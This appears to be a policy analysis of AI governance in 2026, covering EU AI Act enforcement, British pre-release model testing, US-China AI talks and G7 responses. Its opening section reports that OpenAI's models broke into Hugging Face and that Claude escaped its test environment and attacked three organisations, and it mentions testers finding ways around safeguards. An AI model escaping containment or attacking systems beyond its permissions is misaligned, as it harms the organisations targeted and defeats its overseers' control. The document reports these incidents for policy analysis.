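Two incidents tested the European rules in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.

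A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent the requests and were assessing the replies. Some journalists had gone further in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), for example, described an investigation. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and fined nobody.

It may also lack the legal power to punish what happened, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had disputed in October that the Act covers internal research.

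The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, because regulators have little reason to supervise every unfinished model. It is harder to defend once the model has broken into another company's computers. Both companies also signed the code of practice, under which signatories should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a law, and a court might agree with the lawyers.

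Timing could be another difficulty. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August. The duties had already applied for nearly a year, so the companies cannot argue that they had no obligations, but they could well contest a fine for an earlier breach.

Even without a fine, the requests got both companies to answer a public authority's questions about a particular failure, which the Hiroshima Process could not do. The OECD could also have asked them for further information, but there is no public sign that it did, and both companies were still on the register at the end of November.

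On 4 December, the OECD's website carried *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, in which Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) discuss escapes by agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. They argue that governments often cannot estimate how likely or severe an AI accident will be, and should not wait to act until they can. They say governments should instead make society less vulnerable, keep harm from spreading and leave themselves room to change course. They recommend a short guide for policymakers that researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montréal.

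Régis and colleagues wrote as guests, so the OECD has not adopted their view. Their advice is sensible, and a government could follow it without knowing exactly what went wrong at OpenAI. To find that out, it would need either the company's co-operation or a legal power like the Commission's.

### American objections and European delays

The Trump administration opposed these rules long before the Commission used them. In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice in a letter to the Commission. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the French developer Mistral, that could face retaliation over the EU's treatment of American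 firms.

Most of these threats were about digital taxes, online content and competition law more than the AI Act, but they still gave the Commission reason to expect trouble if it fined an American AI developer.

The EU did slow down. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

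American pressure alone does not explain these delays well, because European companies also wanted them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission's proposal could therefore please both its own industry and the White House, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

The proposal did not change the date from which the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most to the large American developers. If the delay had mainly been a concession to the United States, the Commission would have been more likely to postpone that date too.

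European governments were also wary of American plans in late 2026. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) appeared on 12 November, five months after the EU joined Pax Silica, an American coalition on chips and supply chains. The EU was therefore trying to regulate American developers and resist some American plans while remaining in the coalition.

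### British testing

Britain has no general law on advanced AI, but its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has some of the best access to unreleased models of any government body. Its technical staff test the same companies' models for dangerous abilities and look for ways around their safeguards.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department similarly renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

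The new name was easier to defend in Washington, but it also described much of the work the institute was already doing. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 models.

Some of this testing led companies to make changes. In September 2025 OpenAI said British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which resulted in technical fixes. Anthropic wrote that it had restructured one of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around it. These are the companies' own accounts, and both had an interest in appearing co-operative. The OECD's framework does not provide for this kind of testing, in which outsiders try to break a system instead of reading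 about it.

The British government signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None of these agreements is a law, so a company can decide which models to share, how early and with what information, and it can stop sharing them. The AI Security Institute publishes only part of what it finds, so other governments often cannot tell what it knows about a model.

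#### Leadership or a tie to Washington?

The best argument that Britain led is its role in the international network of government testing institutes. Ten members founded the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its co-ordinator.

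Britain had also contributed to the network's technical work. In a 2025 joint exercise on testing AI agents, it led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises help institutes produce comparable results, which is difficult because small differences in how testers set up an agent can change its score. They could also help the G7, whose ministers decided in Paris in May 2026 to discuss comparisons of risk assessments with the network and the OECD.

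The network is a better example of keeping a group together than of replacing the United States. The American centre remained a member, and the new name suited the administration. As with Canada's texts on AI adoption, it seems to have been easier to keep the United States involved once the group spoke less about safety.

Britain's access to models depends less on the US government than it might seem. The American government suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind signed its agreement. The timing suggests that a trade dispute need not stop companies from working with British testers, though DeepMind is a fairly easy case because its headquarters are in London.

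A direct American order, like the one in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's most advanced models, would be much more serious, because most of a British institute's staff would count as foreign nationals. Britain could only ask for an exception, while the Commission could threaten to restrict the company's sales, though it might end up with no model to inspect.

Britain therefore led in technical testing but still depended on American companies and the US government's tolerance. It did little to connect this work with the Hiroshima Process, and no British organisation appears in the OECD's register. The institute could have encouraged the companies whose models it tested to describe the results in their reports, since version 2.0 includes a question about whether any government institute took part in testing.

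### Washington and Beijing

The American government also wanted to work with another state, China, to manage some dangers of AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that such talks could help Washington learn about Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

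On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover US chip export controls, and China had not said by the next day whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xi visited the White House four days later. He called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). At first the summit seemed to have achieved little on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that it had ended without a formal AI agreement.

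Late that night the White House published a list of results that included two on AI. The governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

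China confirmed both results the next day in slightly different terms. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November. These differences hardly matter in practice, but they suggest that the two governments had not negotiated a detailed common text.

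#### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies. Their public positions had changed little since September. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again said AI should stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also told the other leaders that countries should keep technology development open, a position that suits China because the United States limits the chips it can buy. The AI discussions competed for attention with a three-way meeting between Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin, as BNN Bloomberg noted in *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

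Bessent reported a more specific result the following day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

It is hard to judge how much this agreement means, because Bessent described it in an interview without defining a "major" military action or explaining how either country could check what the other did. Even a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would count as involved in the decision. Still, the two leaders had at least discussed a danger in the military use of AI, which the G7's Hiroshima Code does not cover.

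Both governments kept competing despite the talks. Bessent said the technological lead of American companies was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls that week, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

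### How the G7 partners reacted

There is no public sign that the United States consulted other G7 members before it proposed the incident channel or agreed to the dialogue. The United States and China described both as bilateral. France, which held the G7 presidency at the time, had no visible role.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave the clearest reaction of any G7 leader. In Shenzhen on 18 November, the day before Trump met Xi, he urged governments to co-ordinate their oversight of AI and cited risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. He called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

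Carney proposed methods of monitoring AI and a way for countries to share lessons from incidents, EconoTimes reported in *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). He had met Xi on 17 November. The Canadian government's summary of that meeting mentions stronger co-operation but gives no mechanism or timetable.

This was a considerable change from Canada's G7 presidency the year before, when the leaders' statement at Kananaskis mostly promoted the use of AI. Carney was now asking for some of the work that the Canadian texts had left out. He did not openly criticise the American talks with China, and a channel between the two largest AI powers would fit his proposal well. But he made the proposal at a meeting that includes China and Russia, which suggests he did not consider the G7 large enough for the problem.

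In Europe, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) concluded from the September meeting, in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, that neither the United States nor China intended to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation". Her article is an opinion piece and does not show that European governments had asked to take part, but it is consistent with how the US and Chinese governments announced the results.

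The talks with China weakened one of the original US reasons for working through the G7 and OECD. The first Trump administration joined GPAI in 2020 partly to counter China. By late 2026, the second Trump administration was discussing AI accidents with China directly. The closest G7 equivalent was a request by leaders at the Evian summit that their cyber experts share more information about frontier models. If an American model causes an emergency, the US might tell China before it tells Canada or Japan.

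One could defend the American choice because a misunderstanding over an AI-driven cyberattack is far more dangerous between the United States and China than between the United States and Canada, and allies already have other ways to talk to each other. A channel between two rivals also does not prevent either from joining a wider system later. But the G7 partners have no say in what counts as an incident under the bilateral arrangement and no assurance of hearing about one.

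### Whether Europe replaced the United States

Some evidence supports the claim that the EU took over leadership on AI rules from the United States. Five large American developers signed the EU's whole code of practice, and two of them have had to explain serious accidents to EU officials. The OECD also lets companies refer to the code in their reports, which gives European law some influence over the Hiroshima Process.

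The other G7 members did not follow the EU, however. Four of the seven countries lie outside it:

- Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no fines.
- Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was suspended.
- Britain still had no general AI law by December 2026.
- The United States openly opposed the European approach.

In 2026, France wanted the G7 to support wider influence for strict AI rules, but the ministers' declaration did not mention this. Korea, an OECD member outside the G7, came closest to the European model with a binding AI law that took effect in January 2026, though its fines were much smaller than Europe's.

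California and the US federal government can also make developers act. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The federal government can move even faster. Its order in June led Anthropic to shut down two models within days, whereas the Commission took until October to send its questions about breaches disclosed in the summer. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because the Commission has to follow legal procedures that protect companies from arbitrary decisions.

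The EU therefore gained power over companies, including American ones, but not the agreement of the other G7 governments, which had been easier to get with American backing before 2025. European law cannot require Japan, Canada or Britain to adopt the EU's rules.

Enforcement could help or harm the Hiroshima Process. A company that has written a careful risk assessment for Brussels can easily publish some of it through the OECD. But if the Commission opens formal investigations, lawyers may advise companies to publish as little as possible, since regulators could compare a voluntary report with what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI would be the first to have to decide how much to publish, when their next reports to the OECD fall due in 2027.
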